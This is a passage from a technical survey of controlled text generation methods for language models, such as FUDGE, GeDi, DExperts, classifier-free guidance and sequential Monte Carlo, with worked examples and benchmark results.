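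FUDGE still worked well. On the seven topics and 20 openings from PPLM's topic test, annotators judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's without reranking. Fluency was 4.16 for FUDGE and 4.05 for PPLM on a five-point scale. An automatic test counted related words that were not on the list, to check whether the texts covered the topic more broadly. The average was 0.22 different words per text for plain GPT-2, 0.48 for PPLM and 0.59 for FUDGE. The version that adds 4 to the logits averaged 0.14, less than plain GPT-2. FUDGE took 15 minutes to generate all 420 texts, and PPLM took a few hours.

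Running the classifier on all 50,257 possible next tokens would be slow, so FUDGE scores only the 200 that GPT-2 considers most likely and drops the rest. The results depend little on the number of candidates. In the automatic topic test, 100 candidates gave 0.54 words, 200 gave 0.59 and 400 gave 0.61. However, FUDGE can't choose a token outside the top 200, however well it fits the attribute.

The third task was to translate informal Spanish conversations into more formal English. The classifier learned from a collection of formal and informal sentences, so its estimates of whether a sentence would turn out formal were based on that collection rather than on the translation model's own sentences. FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.51. It also slightly raised the BLEU score, which measures words and phrases shared with reference translations, from 16.98 to 17.96. Passing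 the translations through a separate rewriting model raised formality to 0.96 but cut the BLEU score to 7.87, because the rewriting often lost the meaning.

### Scoring every token at once

FUDGE has to run its classifier once for each candidate. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid this by using a class-conditional model as the classifier. They fine-tuned GPT-2 medium with two control codes, one for the attribute and one for its opposite, and used it to steer the much larger GPT-2 XL. Bayes' rule turns the smaller model's probabilities into an attribute score:

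P(a | text) = P(a) × P(text | a) ÷ [P(a) × P(text | a) + P(not a) × P(text | not a)]

Here "text" includes the candidate token. At each step the smaller model runs twice, once with each code in front of the text so far. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program already has the probabilities of the earlier tokens from previous steps, so two runs are enough to score all 50,257 candidates.

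The comparison also cancels out whatever the two codes have in common. Suppose the smaller model was trained on positive and negative film reviews, and the text so far is equally probable under both codes. "Cinematic" has a probability of 0.02 under each, so its score is 0.5. "Delightful" has a probability of 0.009 under the positive code and 0.001 under the negative one, so its score is 0.9. If the smaller model generated text under the positive code, it would produce "cinematic" more than twice as often as "delightful", but as a classifier it favours only "delightful". GPT-2 XL's probabilities account for how well the word fits the text.

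Since the codes describe whole training texts, the score for an unfinished text is in principle the probability that the finished text will have the desired attribute, as in FUDGE. But this probability is based on how film reviewers would finish the text, which may differ from how GPT-2 XL would.

GeDi also departs from the formula. It divides the log probabilities by the number of tokens so far, which pulls the scores towards one half, and then raises the scores to the power of 30. If the two codes are about equally likely and we ignore a scale factor that GeDi learns in training, these two changes cancel out at the thirtieth token. Earlier tokens get a stronger push than Bayes' rule would give them, and later tokens get a weaker one. GeDi also removes many low-scoring tokens.

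GeDi adds little to the running time, as measured on texts of 256 tokens:

| Version | Seconds per token | Time for 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.060 | 15 seconds |
| GPT-2 XL with GeDi | 0.095 | 24 seconds |
| GPT-2 XL with PPLM | 3.116 | 13 minutes |

PPLM used ten updates per token here, and it slowed generation far more than in *Leashing the Inner Demons*. GeDi was about 33 times as fast as PPLM.

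### Tests of GeDi

Krause and colleagues tested whether GeDi could apply a tone learned from film reviews to other kinds of writing by giving several systems the openings of 50 book chapters to continue. Annotators rated how positive each continuation was and how much it resembled a book, both from 1 to 5, and noted whether it read like a film review. In each table cell, the first number is for positive steering and the second for negative.

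| Version | Positivity | Resemblance to a book | Reads like a film review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL without steering | 3.18 | 4.18 | 3% |
| GPT-2 XL with GeDi | 3.65 / 1.98 | 4.19 / 4.02 | 2% / 7% |
| GPT-2 XL with PPLM | 3.53 / 2.62 | 4.14 / 3.96 | 3% / 2% |
| GeDi's smaller model on its own | 3.36 / 2.15 | 2.92 / 2.68 | 61% / 65% |
| CTRL | 2.86 / 2.90 | 3.81 / 3.64 | 10% / 4% |

When the smaller model wrote the text itself, it changed the tone but turned most of the stories into film reviews. When it only scored candidate tokens for GPT-2 XL, the text stayed book-like and the difference in tone was larger. CTRL's star ratings made almost no difference to the tone, and about 30% of its texts read like the Amazon reviews those ratings came from.

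The smaller model in these rows learned both to classify texts and to predict tokens. A version that learned only to predict tokens steered the tone more strongly, to 3.85 and 1.85, but 16% of its negative texts read like film reviews.

Annotators rated the toxicity of 100 texts from each version on a scale from 1 (not toxic) to 3 (toxic). The prompts were online comments that seemed likely to provoke aggressive replies but weren't clearly toxic themselves. The average toxicity rating fell from 1.45 for plain GPT-2 XL to 1.17 with GeDi, while the language quality rating rose from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4.

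At first, GeDi tended to stop mid-sentence. Krause and colleagues explain that the classifier cannot assign a high probability that a text is harmless until the text has ended, so ending it early raises the score. They corrected this by giving the classifier a prior that favours harmless text.

GeDi can also steer towards topics that it has not seen in training. The smaller model learned to judge whether a topic word matched the news article that followed it, using only "world", "sports", "business" and "science". Relevance to those four topics rose substantially, for example from 1.31 to 3.81 out of 5 for sports. The same model could steer GPT-2 XL towards "space", "history" or "climate", probably because GPT-2 had already learned what these words mean. This worked well after short, neutral openings but less well after longer ones. The evidence for steering towards these new topics is printed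 samples.

### Experts and anti-experts

DExperts compares two models more directly. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tune one small model on text with the attribute, the expert, and another on text with the opposite attribute, the anti-expert. At each step they add the difference between the two models' logits to the logits of the fixed model:

new logits = z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻)

The logits z come from the fixed model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. The formula multiplies each token's probability by (P⁺ ÷ P⁻)^α and rescales the results to sum to 1. If α is 2 and a token has a probability of 0.04 under the expert and 0.01 under the anti-expert, its weight rises 16-fold before rescaling.

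This ratio is closely related to Bayes' rule. If the expert and anti-expert were perfect models of text with and without the attribute, P⁺ ÷ P⁻ would be the factor by which the token changes the *odds* of the attribute, meaning its probability divided by the probability of its absence. Bayes' rule instead uses the factor by which the token changes the attribute's probability. The two factors are nearly equal when the attribute is rare, but otherwise using the odds shifts the token probabilities more. In the earlier example, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 correspond to odds of 9, 1.5 and 0.11. Multiplying the token probabilities by these odds and rescaling gives A a probability of 0.70, B 0.29 and C 0.01, compared with 0.35, 0.59 and 0.06 under Bayes' rule. With α = 2, A's probability rises to 0.93.

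The odds have no upper limit, so a very unlikely token could gain an enormous advantage if the anti-expert gave it a probability near zero. DExperts prevents this by first discarding all but the most likely tokens, which together make up 90% of the fixed model's probability.

Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 harmless prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, generating 25 short continuations for each. They used an automatic classifier to measure how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

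| Version | At least one toxic text in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts) | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Expert on its own | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Further training on the least toxic web pages | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small expert and anti-expert | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 |

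The expert alone did little to reduce toxicity, because even the comments nobody had marked as toxic came from online arguments. Subtracting the anti-expert removes what the two sets of comments share, just as contrasting GeDi's two codes cancels out what film reviews have in common. Using only the anti-expert, with the fixed model in the expert's place, also reduced toxicity, but the text was less fluent and more repetitive.

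Human judges saw a smaller effect. They picked DExperts' text as less toxic 10% more often than GPT-2's, and found the two equally fluent. But the automatic test measures whether any of 25 texts is toxic, while the judges compared single texts, most of which were probably harmless with or without steering.

The method needs very little data. Three minutes of fine-tuning on about 650 toxic comments and a matching amount of non-toxic text reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. The method also worked on GPT-3 Ada, which OpenAI offered only through its servers. Although the service returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, the method cut the toxicity rate from 51.5% to 11.1%.

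For sentiment, the expert and anti-expert each learned from about 4,000 film reviews. After neutral prompts, 94% of DExperts' texts were positive, compared with 50% for plain GPT-2, 86% for GeDi and 53% for PPLM. After prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, only 36% of DExperts' texts were positive. GeDi had the highest perplexity of any method in the toxicity test, but annotators in the GeDi paper found no loss of quality. Each team tested its own method, so re-tests by other researchers are a better basis for ranking DExperts and GeDi.

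### Using the model as its own classifier

A fixed model already contains information about topics, so a separate classifier may not be needed. Sun and Lai (2020), in *Conditioned Natural Language Generation using only Unconditioned Language Model*, tried several ways to use this information. One was to score each candidate token by the probability that GPT-2 would write the topic word immediately after it. To steer towards "military", the program takes 12 likely next tokens, runs GPT-2 once on each and checks how probable "military" is as the next word.

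This score has the same weakness as PPLM's word lists. It favours tokens after which the word "military" would fit grammatically, such as "the", over tokens that merely suit the subject. Sun and Lai combined the score with an introductory prompt and changes to GPT-2's internal numbers. The resulting texts scored 2.88 out of 5 for relevance, against 3.07 for PPLM's, and were slightly less fluent. The evidence is weak because only 12 annotators rated the texts, all the texts had the same opening, and Sun and Lai had first picked three reasonable texts out of every ten.

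A more successful approach compares the model's output with and without a prompt. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the prompt given the text is proportional to P(text | prompt) ÷ P(text). If a text is much more probable with the prompt than without it, it fits the prompt well. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, use this ratio as the attribute score. They took the idea from image generators, where it had replaced a separate classifier. For each token, they calculate

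log P(next | text so far) + γ × [log P(next | prompt, text so far) − log P(next | text so far)]

and rescale. With γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, and γ = 1 is ordinary prompting. Larger values exaggerate the difference that the prompt makes. If a word has a probability of 0.10 with the prompt and 0.02 without it, γ = 1.5 gives it a weight of about 0.22. A word with a probability of 0.10 in both cases keeps a weight of 0.10. The formula is DExperts with the prompted model as the expert and the unprompted one as the anti-expert.

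This could make a model's output follow a summary at the top of the page more closely, but it only strengthens what the model already tends to do after such an opening. If the model tends to continue with readers' comments, this makes them more likely.

Guidance can also contrast two prompts, instead of a prompt and no prompt. Sanchez and colleagues contrasted a chatbot's default instruction, to write an appropriate response, with variants such as an instruction to write a sad response. They used a small open chatbot, GPT4All-J, to answer 1,740 combinations of instructions and questions with and without guidance. At γ = 3, people judged that the guided answer followed the instruction better 75% of the time, and it was as relevant to the question as the unguided one. At γ = 4 and above, the guided answers were less relevant.

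The best guidance strength, γ, depends on the task. When small models wrote programs, values of γ above 1.5 worsened the results. The smallest model solved 11.0% of the problems at the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% with γ = 1.1 and 8.6% with γ = 2. Given 100 attempts, it solved 22.0% without guidance but only 20.1% with γ = 1.1, because guidance makes the attempts more alike.

Guidance runs the model twice per token, which takes about as much compute as one run of a model twice the size. Sanchez and colleagues compared the two options on nine standard tests. They found no significant difference on five, and each option did better on two of the other four. Guidance needs less memory, so it suits people whose hardware cannot hold the larger model.

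### Recent uses

Reweighting is still in use with newer models. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes FUDGE alongside proxy tuning, a newer way to adapt a model through its output probabilities without changing its weights. *ECO Decoding* (Shin, Kim and Ko, 2025) refines reweighting by letting the power change from token to token. It measures the entropy of the language model's probabilities and of the attribute scores, which is how evenly each is spread over the leading candidates. The more concentrated of the two gets the higher power, between 1 and 2. The language model therefore counts for more where grammar leaves only one sensible word.

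In a test on short dialogue replies from a model with 176 million parameters, this raised the share of FUDGE's replies that showed the intended emotion from 77.0% to 81.0%, without making them less grammatical. The benefit seems to shrink in larger models. With another classifier-based method, it fell from 2.9 percentage points at 176 million parameters to 0.2 points with the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2.

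In *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026) steer a language model by how long people's eyes rest on each word. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the eye movements of 107 native English speakers to predict how long a reader looks at a word before moving on. While the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 writes a story, the program takes its eight best candidate texts and adds the weighted predicted reading time to each one's log probability. A negative weight favours text with shorter predicted reading times. The two models divide words into tokens differently, which can make predictions for half-finished words unreliable, so the program keeps several drafts and can drop one later.

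They then tracked the eyes of 24 people, half of them native speakers, as they read stories with weights of −2, 0 and +2. The numbers are average changes in reading time per word, in milliseconds, compared with weight 0.

| Readers | Average at weight 0 | Weight −2 | Weight +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 90 | −11 | +30 |
| Others | 130 | −13 | +48 |

Steering clearly worked, though much better for making text harder than for making it easier. Nearly all of the effect came from changes in word length and familiarity. Once Säuberli and colleagues accounted for these, the only clear effect left was an extra 8 milliseconds for non-native readers at weight +2. A formula based on word length and frequency had explained 31.4% of the variation in reading times, compared with 35.5% for the fine-tuned GPT-2. Such a formula might therefore have steered the stories nearly as well, though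 they did not test this. Weights beyond 3 in either direction sometimes made the stories highly repetitive.

Two classifiers can also steer a model in opposite directions. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) rewrites news headlines with one classifier that rewards engaging phrasing and another that penalizes clickbait. Both were trained on prefixes, as in FUDGE. The evidence for the rewriting is five example headlines, and not all of them support it. For example, without the penalty, a headline about Apple and encryption became a plain "What is Behind the Apple Case". With the penalty, it opened with "Behind Closed Doors" and ended with "Encryption Secrets".

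Teachers of English may want a chatbot to use particular grammatical constructions so that learners can practise them. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Glandorf and colleagues (2025) used FUDGE for this with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, choosing from 29 constructions. Their best system, which combined FUDGE with fine-tuning, was 87% accurate when a reply had to contain one construction, but only 50% accurate when it had to contain six.

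## Correcting short-sighted choices by sampling many drafts

FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts normally write a single draft and keep every token they draw, so a bad early estimate affects everything that follows. A program that writes many drafts can compare how they turn out and correct their proportions. The correction is easiest to see with the simplest kind of steering, which only blocks forbidden tokens.

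### What blocking tokens gets wrong

Locally constrained decoding (the greedy constrained decoding of the A/B example) blocks every token that would immediately break a rule, then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens. It is the usual way to make a language model produce valid JSON (a common data format) or valid database queries. In the A/B example, it leaves the probability of A at 0.9, while exact conditioning gives 0.36.

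Blocking tokens later in the text does not correct a short-sighted choice of first token. Suppose texts are two tokens long and the second token decides whether a text has the attribute. The allowed second tokens have a total probability of 0.05 if the first token is A and 0.8 if it is B. Locally constrained decoding always picks an allowed second token, so every text has the attribute, but 90% of the texts still start with A.

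The same short-sightedness can spoil the writing. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, give the example of a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then has no natural way to continue. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, required a keyword to appear on both sides of the word "and". XGrammar, a program for locally constrained decoding, produced an ordinary sentence about an actress who uses an iron to curl her hair, then repeated "end" 46 times before adding "and uses" close to the length limit.

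Locally constrained decoding blocks a token only if no valid text of any length could follow, so a model can keep opening brackets until it runs out of space, leaving the text invalid. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, had Llama 3.1 write instructions to other programs in JSON, with a limit of 128 tokens. Even with four drafts per answer, only 95.3% of the results were valid. Blocking every token after which the text could not be completed within the limit raised this to 100%. Generation took 1.10 times as long as with no rule, compared with 1.08 times for ordinary blocking. However, this stricter version still treats each token as either allowed or forbidden, so it would also leave A at 0.9.

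### Weighting finished drafts

Importance sampling corrects the proportions by giving each draft a weight:

1. Draw M drafts from a *proposal*, which can be any convenient way of generating text, such as locally constrained decoding.
2. Give each draft the weight P(draft) ÷ Q(draft) × score. P is the fixed model's probability, Q is the proposal's, and the score is 1 or 0 for a yes-or-no attribute.
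3. Pick one draft at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

At each step, locally constrained decoding rescales the chosen token's probability by dividing it by the total probability of the allowed tokens, so a draft's weight is the product of these totals. In the two-token example, the total is 1 at the first step. At the second step it is 0.05 after A and 0.8 after B. Out of 1,000 drafts, about 900 open with A and have a combined weight of 45. The other 100 open with B and have a combined weight of 80. B's share of the total weight is 80 ÷ 125 = 0.64, which is the correct share.

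The average weight is 125 ÷ 1,000 = 0.125, which is P(a). For any number of drafts, the average weight is an unbiased estimate of P(a), meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. The distribution of the chosen draft, however, approaches the exact conditional distribution only as the number of drafts, M, grows. With one draft, the weight has no effect because there is no other draft to choose, and B opens the text 10% of the time. This rises to 18% with two drafts, 46% with ten and about 63% with 100.

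The guarantee also requires that the proposal be able to produce every text that has a positive probability under the exact distribution. If the proposal is limited to the 200 most likely tokens at each step, as in FUDGE, some texts will never appear, no matter how many drafts the program writes.

Uneven weights make the drafts less useful. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example it is 125² ÷ 66.25, so the 1,000 weighted drafts are about as useful as 236 equally weighted ones. Rejection sampling would have kept about 125 of 1,000 drafts from the fixed model. With a rare attribute and a poor proposal, one or two drafts may carry nearly all the weight. If the proposal is the fixed model itself, the number of drafts must grow in proportion to 1 ÷ P(a), as Xefteri and colleagues point out,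 which is no better than rejection sampling.

### Copying good drafts and dropping bad ones

Importance sampling finishes every draft, including those that went wrong early. Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights while the drafts, usually called particles, are still growing. For this it needs a provisional score, ψ, that estimates an unfinished draft's continuation probability. The program repeats three steps:

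1. **Extend.** Add one token from the proposal to each draft.
2. **Weight.** Multiply each draft's weight by P(token) ÷ Q(token), and by ψ after the token divided by ψ before it.
3. **Resample.** If the weights have become too uneven, draw M drafts from the current ones with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Then give every draft the average weight.

In the A/B example, suppose the fixed model is the proposal and ψ is correct. After the first token, the 900 drafts that open with A have weights proportional to 0.05, and the 100 that open with B have weights proportional to 0.8. Resampling turns them into about 360 drafts that open with A and 640 that open with B, all with equal weights. The program then divides the rest of its computation between the two openings in the right proportions.

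When a draft ends, the true score replaces ψ. By then the calculation has multiplied by each provisional score once and divided by it once, so errors in ψ do not change the distribution that the method approaches as M grows, provided ψ is never zero for a draft that could still succeed. Errors in ψ do make the method less efficient. If ψ is too low for articles that start slowly, the program will drop most of them and need many more drafts before the larger weights of the few it keeps make up for the loss.

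Resampling also makes the drafts less varied, because copies share the same opening. If someone asks for ten articles, all ten may differ only in their endings. Programs therefore resample only when the effective sample size falls below a set fraction of M, which was a quarter in Xefteri and colleagues' experiments. Ahmed and colleagues warn that the number of drafts needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and that results depend heavily on the proposal.

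### Testing only a few tokens

Locally constrained decoding normally tests every token in the vocabulary at each step, and modern vocabularies often have more than 100,000. There are fast methods for simple grammars, but not for a rule that can be checked only by running an arbitrary program. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling (AWRS), the method of Lipkin and colleagues, tests tokens only as it draws them:

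1. Draw a token from the model's probabilities and test it.
2. If it fails, remove it from the list and draw again from the remaining tokens. Repeat this until a token passes, and add that token to the draft.
3. Continue drawing in the same way until another token passes, which may be the same token again. This extra round is only for the estimate in step 4.
4. Estimate the total probability of the allowed tokens as

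Ẑ = (1 − r) ÷ (n + 1)

Here r is the total original probability of the tokens that failed before the first success, and n is the total number of failures across both rounds. The token added to the draft has exactly the same distribution as in locally constrained decoding. Sequential Monte Carlo can use Ẑ as the weight because its guarantees hold even when the weights are only right on average.

A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to check the formula. Suppose the allowed token has probability 0.2 and the forbidden one 0.8.

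| What the program draws | Probability | Ẑ |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden token first | 0.80 | 0.1 |
| The allowed token, then the forbidden one | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| The allowed token twice in a row | 0.04 | 1 |

The average is 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.2, which is correct, although no single estimate is.

Lipkin and colleagues found that the method typically tests only two or three tokens per step. It takes longer when individual forbidden tokens are about as probable as all the allowed ones together. A model that already tends to follow the rule has fewer such tokens, so the method runs faster with better models.

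The tests used eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The tasks were to write database queries, JSON documents, formal descriptions of a goal, chemical formulas for drug-like molecules, and strings that match a complicated pattern. Each table cell gives the accuracy and the seconds per example. For molecules, accuracy is a drug-likeness score.

| Task | Model alone | Blocking only | Ten drafts, checked at the end | Ten drafts, checked after each token | AWRS, five drafts |
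|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.530 / 0.79 | 0.569 / 1.07 | 0.600 / 2.76 | 0.596 / 2.89 | 0.608 / 5.33 |
| JSON | 0.683 / 2.37 | 0.781 / 3.78 | 0.845 / 6.24 | 0.866 / 6.31 | 0.903 / 10.51 |
| Goals | 0.032 / 1.07 | 0.180 / 0.77 | 0.205 / 4.55 | 0.479 / 3.20 | 0.528 / 2.62 |
| Molecules | 0.150 / 0.52 | 0.568 / 0.58 | 0.539 / 1.96 | 0.549 / 2.04 | 0.568 / 1.52 |
| Patterns | 0.570 / 0.10 | 0.993 / 0.13 | 0.781 / 0.28 | 0.796 / 0.20 | 0.990 / 0.36 |

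The "blocking only" column already uses the rule of never redrawing a failed token. On patterns, testing the whole vocabulary gave about the same accuracy (0.978) but took 6.91 seconds, roughly 50 times as long.

Weighting helped most with goals, where it nearly tripled the accuracy of blocking alone. With queries, AWRS was only 0.008 more accurate than checking ten finished drafts, well within the margin of error, and took almost twice as long. With molecules and patterns, it did no better than blocking. The checkers for these two tasks allow a token only if a valid ending is still possible, so blocking alone nearly always produces a valid text. The pattern test measures only validity, so it cannot show whether the texts come in the right proportions.

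### Learning to look ahead

A rule checker can detect that a draft has already failed, but it usually can't estimate how likely the draft is to succeed. A *twist function* ψ is a provisional score meant to estimate this likelihood, and Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to compute it. FUDGE's classifier estimates the same quantity, but FUDGE has no weights to correct the classifier's errors.

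Training compares openings of texts that have the desired attribute, sampled in the proportions that exact conditioning would give, with openings sampled from the distribution that the current ψ produces. It raises ψ on the first group and lowers it on the second, and it settles when both groups have the same distribution. The texts with the attribute come from sequential Monte Carlo, so the program has to find some successful drafts before it can learn much.

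The trained ψ also improves the proposal, which draws each token in proportion to P(token) × ψ. The weight for each step is then

average of ψ over the possible next tokens ÷ current ψ

with the average weighted by the fixed model's probabilities. With a perfect ψ, the average and the current ψ are always equal, so every weight is 1 and a single draft is enough for an exact sample.

This training is difficult when the attribute is rare. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) showed this in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, using a small model trained on children's stories. They asked for toxic stories and used a classifier's toxicity probability, raised to the tenth power, as the score. Rejection sampling accepted only 0.06% of drafts, so the network had few successes to learn from.

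Their solution is to fine-tune the story model on the drafts that sequential Monte Carlo produces, train a new twist function for the changed model, and repeat. To keep the original target, they multiply the score by the original model's probability for the text and divide it by the changed model's. The first round reduced the KL divergence between the target and the proposal from 7.971 to 7.030, but the second reduced it only to 7.016. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a typical text from the target is still about a thousand times less probable under the proposal than under the target. The method also no longer keeps the model fixed, since each round changes its weights.

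### Imposing a syntax tree

Sequential Monte Carlo is well suited to controlling sentence structure because the program can check the structure word by word. Xefteri and colleagues start with a syntax tree with the words left blank. One tree requires "there", a verb, an adverb, an article and a noun, and "There is always a chance" fits it. GPT-4 answered the same request with "There is clearly a big problem", which has an extra adjective, "big".

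Their provisional score comes from a tagger, a program that labels each word with its place in the tree, using only the words so far. A more accurate tagger, which uses the whole sentence, gives the final score. The results are reported as F1, which here measures the overlap between the requested tree and the generated sentence's tree, with 100 for a perfect match.

| Model and method | F1 |
|---|---|
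| GPT-2 large, unsteered | 12.31 |
| GPT-2 large, 20 drafts, its own proposals | 28.26 |
| GPT-2 large, 6 drafts, proposals that use parts of speech | 93.69 |
| Llama 3 8B, unsteered | 35.33 |
| Llama 3 8B, proposals that use parts of speech | about 93 |
| GPT-4, prompt with five examples | 53.27 |
| GPT-4, prompt that contains a correct sentence | 70.17 |

The proposal mattered far more than the number of drafts. The better proposal multiplies the language model's probabilities by those of a simple model that suggests words for the required part of speech. It raised the score to over 90 with less than a third as many drafts, and more than six drafts added little. But it also restricted the vocabulary, which made GPT-2's sentences repetitive, and more drafts cannot bring back words that the proposal never suggests. The GPT-4 scores show that prompting controlled syntax poorly at the time,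 though later models may do better.

### Grammar exercises for language learners

McCurdy and colleagues used sequential Monte Carlo to make a chatbot practise particular constructions with learners, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". Each construction has a short program that runs two checks. While the model writes, a quick check gives higher scores to drafts that contain a promising cue, such as the word "enjoy". When a draft is finished, a slower check parses the sentence to confirm that it contains the construction.

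With detailed prompts and eight drafts, a model with half a billion parameters produced the required construction 98% of the time, up from 58% with one draft. The best earlier result with prompting was 96%, from a model 140 times larger. Limiting the small model to about 3,400 word forms that an advanced beginner would know lowered its score only to 94%.

They also repeated the test that Glandorf and colleagues had used for FUDGE, with several constructions in one reply, and scored both sets of replies the same way. All results are for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters.

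| Method | One construction | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 81.6% | 65.7% | 65.3% |
| FUDGE with fine-tuning | 86.5% | 66.7% | 59.5% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 8 drafts | 82.5% | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 32 drafts | 86.6% | 74.3% | 68.2% |

With 32 drafts, sequential Monte Carlo did clearly better on three constructions but only matched the fine-tuned system on one. It also slowed the model to 60 words per minute, below the 70 to 90 that a typical learner reads. An automatic judge rated its replies lower than FUDGE's for rich content (3.03 against 4.27) but higher for correct grammar (4.50 against 2.80). The extra drafts explain little of these differences, since the ratings with a single draft were 3.11 and 4.56.

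GPT-5.4 wrote usable checkers for 1,218 of the 1,222 skills in a standard list of English grammar, so they need not be written by hand. With 16 drafts, the checkers steered Llama to the right construction in 88.7% of cases at the lowest level of difficulty and 74.6% at the highest. GPT-5.4 did better when it wrote the sentences itself (95.4% and 95.8%), so the method's main advantage is that it works with a small model that can run on a learner's own device. McCurdy and colleagues always keep the draft with the highest weight instead of picking one at random. That makes sense for an exercise, but the replies then do not follow the exact conditional distribution.

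### Rewards for code and mathematics

In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply sequential Monte Carlo to programs and mathematical answers, using a reward to score drafts. They compare provisional scores based only on the text so far with lookahead scores, for which the model finishes a draft several times and the rewards are averaged. They prove that exact lookahead predicts a draft's final weight with the smallest average error, but finishing every draft at every step would take too long.

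The program writes text in blocks and uses the reward so far to decide which drafts to copy. It looks ahead only when a copied draft has a low reward. In that case, it rewrites the last few blocks and uses the lookahead scores to decide whether to accept the new version. Rewriting also restores some of the variety that copying removes.

With this method and no further training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 87.8% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 78.4% of the mathematics problems in MATH500. Both scores were higher than those of the same model fine-tuned with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. They show that the method finds good answers, but they do not test whether it samples texts in the right proportions. Its two stages aim at slightly different distributions, and both give more weight to texts that were already likely under the model than ordinary conditioning would.

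### Exact answers from a simpler model

A program can compute a simpler model's continuation probabilities exactly instead of estimating the language model's from many drafts. The usual choice is a hidden Markov model, which generates text by moving through a series of unobserved states. Each state depends only on the previous one and each token only on the current state, so the backward calculation from the "sun" and "rain" example works here too.

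One builds the stand-in by sampling many texts from the language model and fitting the hidden Markov model to them. Dang and colleagues generated two million samples in about two hours on a single processor, and fitting took up to three hours more. The rule is a *finite automaton*, a checker with a fixed number of states that reads one token at a time. A checker for the word "library" needs two states. With 128 hidden states and texts of 64 tokens, the backward calculation fills a table of 128 × 2 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, which is trivial for a computer.

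During generation, the program combines the two models:

P(next | prefix, a) ∝ P(next | prefix) under the language model × P(a | prefix + next) under the stand-in

If the second factor were the language model's own continuation probability, this would be the exact rule, and the program would never have to backtrack or restart. DRMacIver gives a short proof of this in *Speeding up conditional sampling with divide and conquer*.

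Zhang and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 with GeLaTo, which handles required keywords. Their Ctrl-G (2024) extended it to any deterministic automaton, in which each token leads to a single next state. In both systems, the stand-in's probability of meeting the rule is exact. The text also obeys the rule, because the second factor is zero for any token that makes a valid ending impossible. But the proportions are only approximate, because the stand-in is not the language model. If the stand-in in the A/B example gives continuation probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 instead of 0.05 and 0.8, B's probability becomes 0.06 ÷ 0.15 = 0.40 instead of 0.64.

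Some short rules need enormous deterministic automata. For example, a rule might require the twentieth token from the end to be a keyword. Because the text could end at any point, the automaton has to track which of the last 20 tokens were keywords, and that takes about a million states. A nondeterministic automaton, which can follow several possibilities at once, needs only about 20. But several paths through it may accept the same text, and an exact calculation must count that text only once.

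Sun and Meel estimate the stand-in's probability for such automata by random sampling. They tested their method, NFA-LM, on 500 rules of kinds that are hard for deterministic automata. The results below are for Gemma-4-E2B, a small open model. Another model rated the quality of the valid texts from 1 to 4.

| Method | Rules met | Average time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
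| XGrammar (blocking) | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

Ctrl-G failed when it ran out of time or memory on large automata. Its quality score covers only the rules it could handle, so its small lead over NFA-LM may be partly due to easier cases.

With the settings in this test, NFA-LM guarantees at least a 90% chance that all its estimates along a given text are within 10% of the stand-in's true values. For the distribution over whole texts, Sun and Meel prove that the error is at most the number of tokens times this tolerance. For 64 tokens, this bound is 6.4, which has no practical value because the error cannot exceed 1. The measured errors were much smaller, at most 0.3% in the 232 cases that an exact program could solve in time. Neither the bound nor the measured errors cover the gap between the stand-in and the language model,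 which Sun and Meel do not bound.

Sequential Monte Carlo can correct for that gap. Dang and colleagues use the stand-in to propose tokens, then weight the drafts by the language model's own probabilities. On JSON instructions, four drafts with their largest stand-in reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for 16 drafts from locally constrained decoding. However, each token took more than nine times as long, so using fewer drafts did not save computation. On database queries, the stand-in did better than simple blocking with four drafts (67.9% against 65.4%) but worse with one (56.2% against 59.8%). The one-draft result makes sense because a single draft gets no correction from its weight.

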